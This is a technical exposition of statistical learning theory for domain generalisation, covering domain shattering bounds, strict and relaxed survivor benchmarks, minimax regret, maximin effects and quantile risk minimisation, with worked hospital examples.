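Each hospital must also supply about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$. (In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues reduce the total to about what one hospital would need, for fixed error parameters, but the number of hospitals must still grow with $D$.)

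The proof treats hospitals as examples and gives each predictor a label at each hospital:

$$f_h(Q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R_Q(h)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{if } R_Q(h)<\tau-\alpha\\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$D$ is then the VC dimension of these partially defined functions. The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. The universal predictor's estimated error is below $\tau-\alpha-\varepsilon$ at every sampled hospital. The chosen predictor's largest estimated error is no higher, so its true errors there are below $\tau-\alpha$ and its labels are all 0.
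2. Imagine a second sample of $n$ hospitals. If a predictor is bad at more than a share $\gamma$ of the population, more than $\gamma n/2$ hospitals in the second sample will probably have label 1.
3. Drawing two samples is the same as drawing $2n$ hospitals and splitting them at random. For one fixed pattern of labels, the chance that every 1 lands in the second half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^n$.
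4. Multiply this chance by the number of possible patterns, and choose $\gamma$ so that the result is small.

Undefined labels complicate the last step, because filling them in carelessly could create too many patterns. Alon and colleagues showed in 2022 that some way of filling them in leaves at most $n^{O(D\log n)}$ patterns. The exponent would be of order $D$ if every label were defined, so the theorem has an extra factor of $\log n$ because of the undefined ones.

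### How close the theorem is to the best possible

The theorem overstates the number of hospitals needed for some families. Suppose no two hospitals share any type of patient, and the learner knows every hospital that might exist but not which ones are in the population. It can then combine the best rule for each hospital into one predictor without sampling any hospitals, however large $D$ is.

To prove a lower bound, Dwork, Hu and Shao therefore add a few hospitals to the family. One is an easy hospital where every predictor in $H$ is perfect. They also give each of the $D$ shattered hospitals a mirror image, in which a share

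$$\lambda=\frac{\tau-\alpha}{1-\tau}$$

of the patients come from the original hospital with their outcomes reversed and the rest come from the easy one. In the example, $\lambda$ is 29%. A rule in $H$ with an error of 15% at the original has an error of 24% at the mirror image, and no predictor can be below 22% at both. The additions leave $D$ unchanged.

Now let most of the population be copies of the easy hospital. For each of the $D$ pairs, a coin toss decides whether the population includes the original or the mirror image. Some rule in $H$ still has an error below 20% at every hospital in the population. But if the sample contains neither member of a pair, the learner can only guess which one exists, and it will have an error of at least 22% about half the time. If the pairs together make up a share of order $\gamma$ of the population, the learner needs on the order of $D/\gamma$ hospitals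 to see most of them. In general, the bad share cannot fall faster than

$$\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a factor of $\log^2 n$, but it is for a stricter error limit of just under 22%, compared with 30% for the upper bound.

### How many domains a hypothesis class can require

The lactate rules have a VC dimension of 1 but can shatter three hospitals, so $D$ can exceed $d$. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that it never exceeds the order of

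$$d\log(1/\alpha).$$

The proof is a counting argument. Shattering $D$ hospitals takes $2^D$ predictors, and any two of them must differ in error by more than $\alpha$ at some hospital. About $D/\alpha^2$ well-chosen patients per hospital are enough to detect all these differences, so no two of the predictors can give the same labels to the combined set of about $D^2/\alpha^2$ patients. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ patients in at most $(em/d)^d$ ways. This number must be at least $2^D$ when $m$ is the size of the combined set, which gives the bound.

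Some classes reach this order. As a lactate threshold rises, the error at a hospital can move above and below 30% many times, but each move requires its own group of patients, so the more moves there are, the smaller they must be. Shattering $D$ hospitals in this way can take about $2^D$ moves at one of them, which leaves a margin of order $2^{-D}$. The construction shatters four hospitals at a margin of one percentage point and seven at a tenth of a point. For a VC dimension of $d$, it uses $d$ types of patient, each with its own threshold.

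A class is learnable in the ordinary sense if its VC dimension is finite. For any fixed margin, $D$ is then finite too, so a finite number of random hospitals is enough, whatever the hospitals are like. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because a random sample of hospitals is unlikely to miss a common kind. If 5% of hospitals treat children, 60 random hospitals will include at least one that does about 95% of the time. If children's hospitals are much rarer, the sample may include none, but they then fit within the share $\gamma$ of hospitals on which the guarantee allows failure.

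The general bound can still be large, at about 4,600 hospitals for $d=100$, a margin of 10 points and $\gamma=5\%$, ignoring constants and the logarithms of $n$. Far fewer may be enough if the hospitals are similar. Suppose they share a labelling rule, and no type of patient is more than about 23% more common at one hospital than at another. A rule with an error below 20% at one hospital then has an error below 25% at all of them, so a single hospital is enough however rich $H$ is. More generally, suppose every hospital is close to one of $N$ typical hospitals, meaning that if a rule has an error of at most $\tau$ at either hospital, its errors at the two differ by at most $\alpha/2$. No two hospitals close to the same typical one can be shattered, so $D$ is at most $N$. Dwork, Hu and Shao say that $D$ is generally hard to compute, so researchers will seldom know which case they are in.

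### Whether real domains are random draws

Most studies use whatever source domains had data. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues point out that diagnostic tools come from well-funded research centres, while many patients live far from one. They consider an extreme case in which all the observed populations are identical. If the populations came from 60 hospitals drawn at random, this would be strong evidence that nearly all hospitals are alike, but if the hospitals were included because they are rich, it may show only that rich hospitals are alike.

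The web pages used by Garg and colleagues have the same problem. Faculty pages made up 20% to 24% of the data from each of the four source universities but 47% of the test data.

Countries with good health records are not a random sample of all countries either, nor are past years a random sample of all years. If treatment improves steadily, each future year will differ from all the past ones in the same direction. The domains can also be dependent on one another. If 60 hospitals belong to five chains, each with one central laboratory, they may provide little more information than five independent draws.

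Even when the domains are drawn at random, there may be too few of them. The Dutch intensive care study had three hospitals, and a test on the PACS images has three source domains. A predictor that does badly at a fifth of all hospitals would still do well at all three hospitals in a random sample about half the time.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the error on the remaining share $\gamma$ of domains, where it may be as high as 100%. Quantile risk minimisation leaves out a share of domains in the same way. The hospitals where the predictor fails may all be of one kind. If 10% of hospitals are rural and $\gamma$ is 5%, the predictor could fail at half of the rural hospitals and still meet the goal. The guarantee also counts hospitals equally whatever their size, so the 5% where the predictor fails may treat far more than 5% of patients.

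## If nothing is assumed about the target

All the guarantees so far depend on an assumed link between the sources and the target, which someone has to justify. A rural clinic may have nobody who can. Clinical models often perform worse at a new hospital, as Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, and a small clinic may be unable to correct a model that does. *Rural Medical Centers Struggle to Produce Well-Calibrated Clinical Prediction Models* starts from the hypothesis that many smaller and rural providers see too few patients to adjust a model to their own population.

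Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, treated this as a question of fairness, since publicly funded research at leading hospitals should also benefit remote patients. They assumed that some signal predicts well in every population, though it may not be the best predictor in any of them, and asked whether a learner can find it from a few populations' records. Their method trains one network to predict outcomes from a representation of each patient, while a second network is trained to identify the patient's hospital from the same representation. The training loss rises when the second network is correct, which favours representations that leave out whatever is peculiar to one hospital. But their guarantee for unseen hospitals needs a limit on how far those hospitals diverge from the sources. *Rural Readiness* drops that requirement and changes the goal.

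### Competing with the worst survivor

Dwork and colleagues ask only for as much as the sources justify. Each source rules out the predictors whose error there is above a limit $\beta$. The predictors that remain, the survivors, form the *strict benchmark*:

$$S_\beta=\{h\in H:\;R_{P_i}(h)\le\beta\ \text{ for every source } i\}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must output a predictor $\hat h$ that satisfies

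$$R_Q(\hat h)\;\le\;\max_{h\in S_\beta}R_Q(h)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every target } Q.$$

They call this task *adversarial domain generalisation* because an adversary may choose both the sources and the target. (Other researchers use the same name for methods like that of Deng and colleagues.) The only assumption is that some predictor in $H$ has an error of at most $\alpha$ on every source, for some $\alpha$ below $\beta$, though it may do badly on the target. The learner only has to find one survivor, since any survivor meets the goal.

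The strength of the guarantee depends on which rules survive. In the children's hospital example, the rules $f$ and $g$ both survive if all the sources treat only adults, so the guarantee allows an error of 30%. Suppose we add a source where the children on whom the two rules disagree make up 25% of the patients, and set $\beta$ to 20%. If $g$ is true, $f$ errs on 25% of patients there and does not survive. Only $g$ is left, so the learner's error at the children's hospital is at most $\varepsilon$. But if $H$ contains every possible rule for children and no source treats any, some surviving rule is wrong about every child, so the guarantee allows any error at the children's hospital.

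Without a link between source and target, a lower source error is no reason to prefer one survivor over another. In the earlier example about reweighting, one rule erred on 1% of source patients and another on 2%, and either could be wrong about every patient at the target. The two-target argument applies to any two survivors that disagree about some type of patient. If the target contains only that type, any fixed predictor is wrong about everyone if one of the two rules is true, and so is the worst survivor. So no fixed predictor is guaranteed a lower error than the worst survivor's on every target. Randomness can improve on this somewhat. Tossing a coin for each disputed child gives an expected error of 15% whichever rule is true, which is half the benchmark.

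### What happens if an earlier assumption is true

The guarantee can be much stronger for some targets, without any change to the algorithm. If the target is a mixture of the sources, every survivor has an error of at most $\beta$ on it, so the learner's error is at most $\beta+\varepsilon$. If the target and one source share a labelling rule, and every kind of patient is at least half as common at that source as at the target, every survivor's error on the target is at most $2\beta$. Neither bound requires telling the learner which condition holds, or whether either does.

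Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, worked out a version of this idea for a single source. They measure excess risk, $\mathcal E$, which is a predictor's risk minus the lowest risk in $H$, and define the *weak modulus* as

$$\delta(\epsilon)=\sup\{\mathcal E_Q(h):\;h\in H,\;\mathcal E_P(h)\le\epsilon\},$$

the largest excess risk on the target among predictors that are nearly optimal on the source. They show that many popular measures of distance between domains, including the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues and the Wasserstein distance, give upper bounds on this quantity. The bounds can be loose. The divergence, for example, counts disagreements between all pairs of rules in $H$, including rules that the source records have already eliminated.

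Invariance assumptions, by contrast, give a reason to choose among the rules that $\beta$ keeps. In the test with coloured digits, the colour rule does better than the shape rule at both sources, so any $\beta$ high enough to keep the shape rule also keeps the colour rule. The benchmark therefore allows the colour rule's 90% error at the target, where someone who knew that colour was unreliable could get 25% error.

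### What elimination costs

To find a survivor, the learner can take the same number of records from every hospital and discard each rule whose observed error at any hospital is above the midpoint $(\alpha+\beta)/2$. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 20%, the cut-off is 15%. With enough records, the universal predictor stays below the cut-off everywhere, and any rule with a true error above 20% at some hospital exceeds it there. The learner then returns any rule that is left. In total this takes about

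$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

records, up to constants and logarithms. The first factor comes from sampling noise. An error rate near $\beta$, estimated from $m$ records, is typically off by about $\sqrt{\beta/m}$, and this has to be smaller than the gap $\beta-\alpha$.

For a class of VC dimension 100 and a 5% chance of failure, each hospital has to supply about 2,060 records, so 50 hospitals supply 103,000. A stricter limit leaves fewer rules but requires more records. Lowering $\beta$ to 15% raises the total to about 309,000, and raising it to 30% reduces the total to 39,000. These counts don't include computing time, and comparing every rule in a rich class is usually infeasible.

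A learner that only has to do well on the sources needs about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ records, or 15,000 with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Its predictor would have an error of at most 20% at every source, but it is usually a random choice or a vote among many rules, which may not be survivors themselves. In the earlier example with one perfect rule, a random choice among 50 flawed ones had an error of only 0.8% at each hospital where one of them fails. If the sources expose the flaws in all the other rules, the perfect rule is the only one guaranteed to survive. It is still right at the target, where all 50 flawed rules could be wrong about every patient.

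### The hidden rule

Dwork and colleagues prove that the factor $k$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that decides where to sample as it goes and may return a predictor from outside $H$. Their construction hides one good rule among many that look almost as good:

1. Every patient has $kM+1$ yes-or-no measurements, and each rule uses one measurement as its prediction of the outcome.
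2. One hidden rule has error $\alpha$ at every hospital. The other rules form $k$ blocks of $M$. The rules in block $s$ have an error slightly above $\beta$ at hospital $s$ and $\alpha$ everywhere else, so the hidden rule is the only survivor.
3. At the target, the measurements are independent coin tosses, and the outcome always equals the hidden rule's measurement. The hidden rule is perfect there, and every other rule is wrong half the time.
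4. If the learner's predictor has a target error below 25%, it is closer to the hidden rule than to any other, so anyone who sees it can work out which rule was hidden.

Only records from hospital $s$ can separate the hidden rule from the rules in block $s$. Even if the learner knows which $M+1$ rules are the candidates there, each record shows only which of them were wrong about one patient. The errors are independent, and one candidate errs slightly less often than the rest. Finding it takes on the order of $\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\log M$ records. The same is true at every hospital, and records from one don't help with the task at another, so the numbers of records required add up. A class of VC dimension $d$ allows $M$ to be about $2^d/k$, so $\log M$ is of order $d$. A similar construction gives the $\log(1/\delta)$ term.

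In the running example, it takes about 94 bits to name one rule out of $2^{100}/50$, and each record gives at most about 0.05 bits of information about the answer. The learner therefore needs roughly 1,700 records from each hospital, or 85,000 in total, so the estimate of 103,000 is not much too high for this class. The same bound holds for any slack $\varepsilon$ below 25 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues also prove that it still holds if the learner gets a small labelled sample from the target.

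The cost falls for some classes. Suppose that every majority vote among rules in $H$ is itself a rule in $H$, and that $\beta$ is more than twice $\alpha$. A vote errs at most twice as often as its members do on average, so the vote from a learner that does well on the sources is a survivor. This takes about

$$\frac{d+k+\log(1/\delta)}{(\beta-2\alpha)^2}$$

records. Lactate thresholds meet the condition, because a vote among thresholds is the same as using the median threshold. Rules that flag an interval of levels don't, because a vote among three intervals can flag two separate ranges. With $\alpha$ at 10% and $\beta$ at 30%, a class that met the condition would need about 15,000 records instead of 39,000. With $\beta$ at 20%, the result does not apply. Dwork and colleagues call the condition a strong one.

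### Forgiving a few sources

A predictor that works at 49 of 50 hospitals may be worth keeping, especially if there is something odd about the fiftieth. The *relaxed benchmark* keeps every predictor whose error exceeds $\beta$ on at most a share $\gamma$ of the sources. The cost becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac1\gamma\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, the relaxed benchmark requires about 21,000 records in the running example, compared with 103,000 for the strict benchmark. The relaxed requirement doesn't depend on the number of hospitals, so it would still be about 21,000 records with 5,000 hospitals, while the strict benchmark would require about 10 million.

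The saving comes from the rules that fail at only a few hospitals. Under the strict benchmark, the learner has to eliminate a rule that fails at a single hospital, so it must examine all 50. Under the relaxed one, it has to eliminate only rules that fail at six or more, and a hospital picked at random exposes such a rule at least 12% of the time. One of the two algorithms in *Rural Readiness* works like this:

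1. Pick a hospital at random and take a small batch of records from it, about $\beta/(\beta-\alpha)^2$ of them (20 in the example) times a logarithmic factor.
2. Give a strike to every rule that errs on more than 15% of the batch.
3. Repeat for about $\frac1\gamma(d+\log(1/\delta))$ batches, or roughly 1,000, and return the rule with the fewest strikes.

A batch is far too small to estimate the error of every rule in the class at that hospital. It only has to give the correct result for each rule most of the time, because the large number of batches makes up for occasional wrong results. The other algorithm pools the records from every possible set of six hospitals and discards any rule that does badly on at least one of these pools. For 50 hospitals there are nearly 16 million such sets, though the same records can be reused for many of them.

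No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the 50 hospitals consist of eight distinct hospitals, each repeated at least six times. A rule that fails at one of the eight then fails at six or more of the 50, so the relaxed benchmark is the same as the strict benchmark for eight hospitals. The earlier lower bound therefore applies with $k=8$.

The relaxation has a drawback that the number of records does not reflect. Suppose four of the 50 sources treat children, with the disputed children making up 25% of patients at each, and $g$ is true. The strict benchmark eliminates $f$, but the relaxed benchmark keeps it because four hospitals are only 8% of the total. The error allowed at the children's hospital then rises from zero to 30%. Dwork and colleagues offer the relaxation to users who believe a few sources may be anomalous, but it lets the learner ignore those sources, and a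 remote population may well have more in common with them than with the typical ones.

### Random draws

The case for the relaxed benchmark is better if the hospitals are random draws from one population, since a predictor that fails at few of the sampled hospitals probably fails at few hospitals in general. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the relaxed benchmark has an error above $\beta+\eta$ on at most a share

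$$\gamma+C\big(\sqrt{\gamma a}+a\big),\qquad a=\frac{D\log^2(2k)+\log(2/\delta)}{k},$$

of the population. Here $\eta$ is a margin that the user chooses, $C$ is a constant and $D$ is the domain shattering dimension.

For fixed $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the learner needs on the order of $d$ labelled records in total. The min-max training of Dwork, Hu and Shao needs on the order of $kd$ records, because it estimates every predictor's error at every sampled hospital. The learner does not need fewer hospitals, because $k$ still has to be large compared with $D$. The share of bad hospitals also includes $\gamma$, so if at most about 5% of hospitals may be bad, $\gamma$ has to be of that order too, and the learner needs on the order of $d/0.05$ records.

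Limiting the bad share to 5% takes about $D/0.05$ hospitals, so $kd$ is about $D$ times as large as $d/0.05$. Ignoring logarithms, the saving is a factor of three if $D$ is 3, and more than 200 if $D$ is near its maximum for a VC dimension of 100 and a margin of 10 points. This comparison is with only one way of carrying out min-max training, and Dwork and colleagues do not show that other methods for randomly drawn hospitals must use $kd$ records.

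The theorem limits the failures of each survivor separately. If there are 20 survivors and each fails at a separate 5% of hospitals, every hospital has a survivor that fails there. A guarantee to do as well as the worst survivor would then be weak at every hospital, even though the predictor the learner returns would fail at only 5% of them.

### Judging the survivors

A doctor at the rural clinic wants to know how often the tool will be wrong, but the benchmark does not give an error rate. Someone has to judge whether the surviving predictors are good at the clinic, which means judging how the clinic relates to the sources. The choice of $H$ also matters, because if $H$ contains only $f$, the learner can meet the guarantee without any records, even if $f$ errs on 30% of the clinic's patients.

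*Rural Readiness* dates from October 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply yet. Research on sets of equally good models suggests that the survivors can be reliable or unreliable, depending on the shift. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) finds that, under a small covariate shift, models that were good before the shift stay close to the best model after it. When the researchers altered 6% of a dataset, more than 80% of the models stayed in the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are nearly optimal for given data.

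*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes five policies that behaved identically on a task with five jobs but had different success rates with six to ten. Some way of combining the policies' actions succeeded every time, but no one could have told which from their behaviour on the five-job task.

Developers can look for this problem before deployment. The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models to be about equally accurate on the source data while behaving differently elsewhere. If it finds many such models, the source data leave much of how a model should behave elsewhere undetermined, and developers cannot reliably choose among the models by testing more on the same kind of data.

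Testing at another hospital can eliminate more predictors, but the results may not hold at a third. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compared models that read images from swallowed capsule cameras. The ranking on the source images carried over to one outside collection much better than to another, and only testing on each collection could reveal this. One model ranked eighth on the source and second on one of the outside collections, so a team that tested only its top few models would have missed it. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which studied six groups of patients, warns that a model may pass a test at one or two outside hospitals only because their patients happen to have risks similar to those in the training data.

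## Whether to minimise the worst loss, the worst regret or the loss on most domains

Researchers who agree on a target family can still disagree about what to minimise over it. Suppose the target is one of two hospitals. At the first, outcomes are so hard to predict that even the best predictor in $H$ errs on 40% of patients. At the second, the best predictor errs on 5%. The learner has to choose between predictors A and B:

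| | Error at first hospital | Error at second | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 39% | 40% | 34 points |
| B | 41% | 5% | 41% | 1 point |

The worst-case objective selects A, because A's worst loss is 40% and B's is 41%. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, A makes 10 fewer errors than B at the first and 340 more at the second. B is far better when judged by *regret*, another name for excess risk over the best predictor in $H$.

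### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose the objective

$$\min_{h\in H}\;\max_{Q\in U}\Big[R_Q(h)-\min_{h'\in H}R_Q(h')\Big].$$

Their learner has $n$ records from one training distribution and a finite list of weightings, each of which turns that distribution into a possible target. The learner first trains a separate predictor for each target on the reweighted records, and uses that predictor's average loss to estimate the lowest loss possible on that target. It then plays the game from multi-distribution learning, using the same records throughout, except that the opponent raises the weights of targets with high regret instead of high loss.

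If no kind of record is more than $B$ times as common at a target as in the training data, the worst regret can get within about $B/\sqrt n$ of the lowest possible, ignoring the complexity of $H$ and of the list. For squared error, the gap can shrink as fast as $B/n$ if $H$ contains all averages of its members and some predictor has almost no regret on any target. Agarwal and Zhang prove that training for the worst risk cannot in general approach the lowest possible worst risk faster than $1/\sqrt n$, even with squared error and an $H$ that contains all such averages. Regret is easier to estimate because noise in the records affects both the predictor and the benchmark, so much of it cancels.

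The method needs a lot of computation. Estimating the lowest losses takes a training run for every target, and the analysis uses about $n^2$ rounds of retraining, or 100 million for 10,000 records. These estimates can also be wrong. If a neural network can memorise a small hospital's records, the estimated lowest loss there is zero, and the estimated regret equals the risk.

For mixtures of the sources, the learner again only has to consider the sources themselves. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove this for squared error, and the reason is simple. Separate predictors for each source do at least as well as a single one for the mixture, so

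$$R_{Q_\lambda}(h)-\min_{h'}R_{Q_\lambda}(h')\;\le\;\sum_i\lambda_i\Big[R_{P_i}(h)-\min_{h'}R_{P_i}(h')\Big],$$

and the right-hand side is at most the largest source regret.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to unseen groups from the same population as the sources. The extended guarantee covers every group in the population, not just most of them, but requires that groups with nearly the highest regret are not too rare. If a random group's regret is within $t$ of the maximum with probability proportional to $t^2$, halving the error due to unseen groups takes about four times as many source groups.

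### Where regret can mislead

Take the earlier example with only one kind of patient, in which everyone dies at the first hospital and half die at the second. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0 at the first hospital and $\log2$ at the second. Setting the two regrets equal gives a forecast of 80%:

| Method | Chance of death | Loss at first hospital | Loss at second | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
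| Pooled training | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Lowest worst loss | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lowest worst regret | 80% | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Minimising regret produces the highest worst loss of the three, higher even than that of pooled training. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that a regret-optimal decision may protect less against the worst case than one that takes the predicted distribution as correct, because it accepts a higher loss in the worst case for a lower one in the best case.

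Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a case where the worst risk is arguably the better guide. One predictor has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two domains, and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second seems clearly preferable. But $H$ also contains a third predictor, with a risk of 0 on the first domain and 1 on the second. Nobody would use this predictor, but because of it, both of the others have their largest regret on the first domain. The first predictor has a slightly lower risk there, so minimax regret selects it.

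In some problems, the two objectives do about equally well. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study targets within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the source. For very small shifts, even pooled training has a worst regret within a constant factor of the best possible. For larger shifts its regret can be arbitrarily large, but minimising the worst risk still comes within a constant factor if there is only one outcome to predict. With $p$ inputs and $m$ outcomes, it can be worse by a factor of order

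$$\sqrt{\min(p,m)}+\sqrt{m/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa\ge2$ measures how sensitive the problem is to small shifts. For 100 inputs, 100 outcomes and $\kappa=4$, that is about 15, ignoring constants. Minimising regret avoids this loss. So does a simpler method, which adds $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared largest singular value of the coefficient matrix to the ordinary training loss.

Control engineers also minimise regret because robust controllers can be too cautious. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that, in experiments with small training samples, its regret-based controllers can outperform existing ones that use Wasserstein balls.

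### Maximin effects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, compare a linear model with a much weaker benchmark, which predicts the average outcome for everyone. If outcomes are measured from their average, the *explained variance* of a model with coefficients $\beta$ is

$$V(\beta)=\mathbb E[Y^2]-\mathbb E[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2].$$

The *maximin effect* is the $\beta$ whose smallest explained variance over all groups is as large as possible.

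Suppose two independent inputs each have variance 1. The first has a coefficient of 1 in every group, and the second has a coefficient $\eta$ that is spread evenly between −4 and 6 across groups. Pooled training gives both inputs a coefficient of 1. The pooled model's explained variance in a group is $2\eta$, which ranges from 12 down to −8, and a negative value means its predictions are worse than always predicting the average. The maximin effect keeps the first coefficient at 1, sets the second to 0, and explains a variance of 1 in every group.

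When the inputs have the same distribution in every group, the maximin effect is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the groups' coefficients. If one of these weighted averages equals zero, the method predicts the average outcome for everyone. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat that result as a warning that ordinary regression may be misleading.

They also forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead, using the last five minutes of returns on twelve futures. Ordinary least squares did well early in the training period but much worse on later test data, even though it had over half a million training observations for 60 coefficients. The maximin model, which used three blocks of the training period as groups, performed about as well on the test data as in training.

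Mo and colleagues object that the zero benchmark pulls the coefficients towards zero, even when the groups share a large effect. The following example compares the criteria for one input with variance 1. The first group supplies 90% of the records and has a coefficient of 2 and a noise variance of 1. The second group has a coefficient of 4 and a noise variance of 9.

| Criterion | Coefficient | Squared error in first group | Squared error in second group |
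|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (pooled training) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| Worst loss | 4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Worst regret | 3 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Smallest explained variance | 2 | 1.0 | 13.0 |

Minimising the worst loss fits only the second group because that group is noisier. The maximin effect depends only on the first group because it has less variance to explain. Minimising the worst regret gives 3 whatever the noise levels and the groups' shares of the records.

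### Good performance on most domains

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* keeps the raw risk but ignores a small share of the domains. The user picks a share $\alpha$, such as 90%, and the learner minimises the risk level that holds on that share:

$$\min_{h,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{Q\sim\mathcal M}\big[R_Q(h)\le t\big]\ge\alpha .$$

(Dwork, Hu and Shao fix the level $t$ instead and bound the share of domains that exceed it.)

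To estimate this level, the method computes the predictor's average loss on each source, replaces each value with a small bell curve, and adds the curves up. It then trains the predictor to lower the $\alpha$-quantile of the resulting distribution. This distribution extends past the largest of the average losses, so it allows for a target where the loss is higher than on any source.

At $\alpha=50\%$, the objective is the median risk, which is the average if the two coincide for every predictor. At 100%, it is the worst risk over all domains that can occur. The estimator behaves differently near 100%, which is easiest to see with a single bell curve fitted to all the source risks. The estimated quantile is then

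$$\bar R+z_\alpha s,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean source risk, $s$ is the standard deviation between sources, and $z_\alpha$ rises from 0 at 50% to infinity at 100%. As $\alpha$ approaches 100%, training increasingly favours equal risks over low ones. In the test with coloured digits, the colour rule has source errors of 20% and 10%, so $\bar R$ is 15% and $s$ is 7.1 points. The shape rule errs on 25% in both. The learner prefers colour until $\alpha$ exceeds about 92%.

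On the digits, the method reached 71.4% accuracy when it started from a pooled model and 53.4% when it started from scratch. Pooled training alone reached 27.9%, and a model trained on grey digits reached 72.1%. With only two source domains, $\alpha$ controls how cautious the method is but can't be read as a probability, because that requires many domains.

The main experiment had 243 training domains, each a wildlife camera, and 48 test cameras. The task was to identify 182 animal species.

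| Loss on test cameras | Average | Median | 90% quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=50\%$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=90\%$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=99\%$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO, which trains for the worst camera, did worse on the worst test camera than pooled training. The quantile models did better throughout, but their results did not quite match the theory. The model for $\alpha=90\%$ beat the one for 50% even at the median, and its average loss was lower than that of pooled training, which minimises the average. One possible explanation in the paper is that the test cameras may not be random draws from the same population. A second experiment, on molecules, fits the theory better. With $\alpha=99\%$, the worst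 loss fell from 16.0 to 7.2, while the average rose only from 0.051 to 0.053.

### Choosing the degree of caution at deployment

The engineer who trains a medical model is usually not the doctor who uses it, and may not know how cautious the doctor wants to be. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) therefore train a single model $h(x,\lambda)$ that takes the degree of caution $\lambda$ as an extra input, which the doctor sets at deployment.

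For each $\lambda$, the model should have a low average risk on the worst $1-\lambda$ share of the sources. If a predictor errs on 5%, 10%, 15% and 40% of patients at four hospitals, this average is 17.5% at $\lambda=0$, 27.5% at $\lambda=0.5$ and 40% at $\lambda=1$. Unlike a quantile, the average reflects the size of the worst errors. The 75% quantile here is 15%, and would still be 15% if the fourth hospital's error were 90%.

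Training has to work for all values of $\lambda$ without assuming which ones users will choose. At each step, the algorithm chooses weights for the caution levels that make the weighted average of their gradients as small as possible. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction improves the model at every level.

Singh and colleagues measured each model's largest shortfall from the ideal model over all levels of caution. In predicting bicycle rentals, the largest shortfall was 0.42 for their model, 0.66 for a model trained for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained for the average. On a version of the coloured digits with ten sources, their model reached 95.8% accuracy where colour followed the pattern found in most of the training data, and 70.3% where that pattern was fully reversed. In the same two cases, pooled training reached 96.1% and 28.3%, and invariant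 risk minimisation reached 72.0% and 67.7%.

But the two results for their model come from different settings of $\lambda$. To get both, a user has to know which kind of target they face, which is a matter of fact rather than preference. Singh and colleagues also concede that users may struggle to state how cautious they want to be, and that their method takes more computation.

### When the maximum is the right criterion

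A regret of only one point doesn't help patients at a hospital where the tool errs on 41% of cases. If a regulator bans any tool with an error above 30%, the hospital needs to know the risk itself. Regret can also hide a fixable problem. Suppose deaths at rural hospitals depend on a measurement that the records leave out. Every predictor in $H$ then does badly there, and regret subtracts the best one's errors as if they were unavoidable, although collecting the measurement would prevent many of them.

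Someone who gives priority to the worst-served group can defend even predictor A, because it is slightly better for the patients with the highest error. Whether 10 fewer errors for them justify 340 more for others is a moral question. A goal that covers only most domains is harder to defend as fair.

The worst loss is also the natural criterion if an opponent chooses the target. Spammers will send whatever kind of message a filter misses most often. If the filter's guarantee leaves out 10% of the kinds of message, they will send those. Regret is the wrong measure of what spammers can achieve, because they don't care whether a better filter could have caught the message.

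The noisiest source also does not always spoil the result. Freni and colleagues predicted house values in California with random forests, which average many decision trees, using 20 counties as sources and five unseen ones as targets. In four of five such tests, minimising the largest source error gave the lowest worst error of all the methods compared. In the fifth, its worst error was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary forest.

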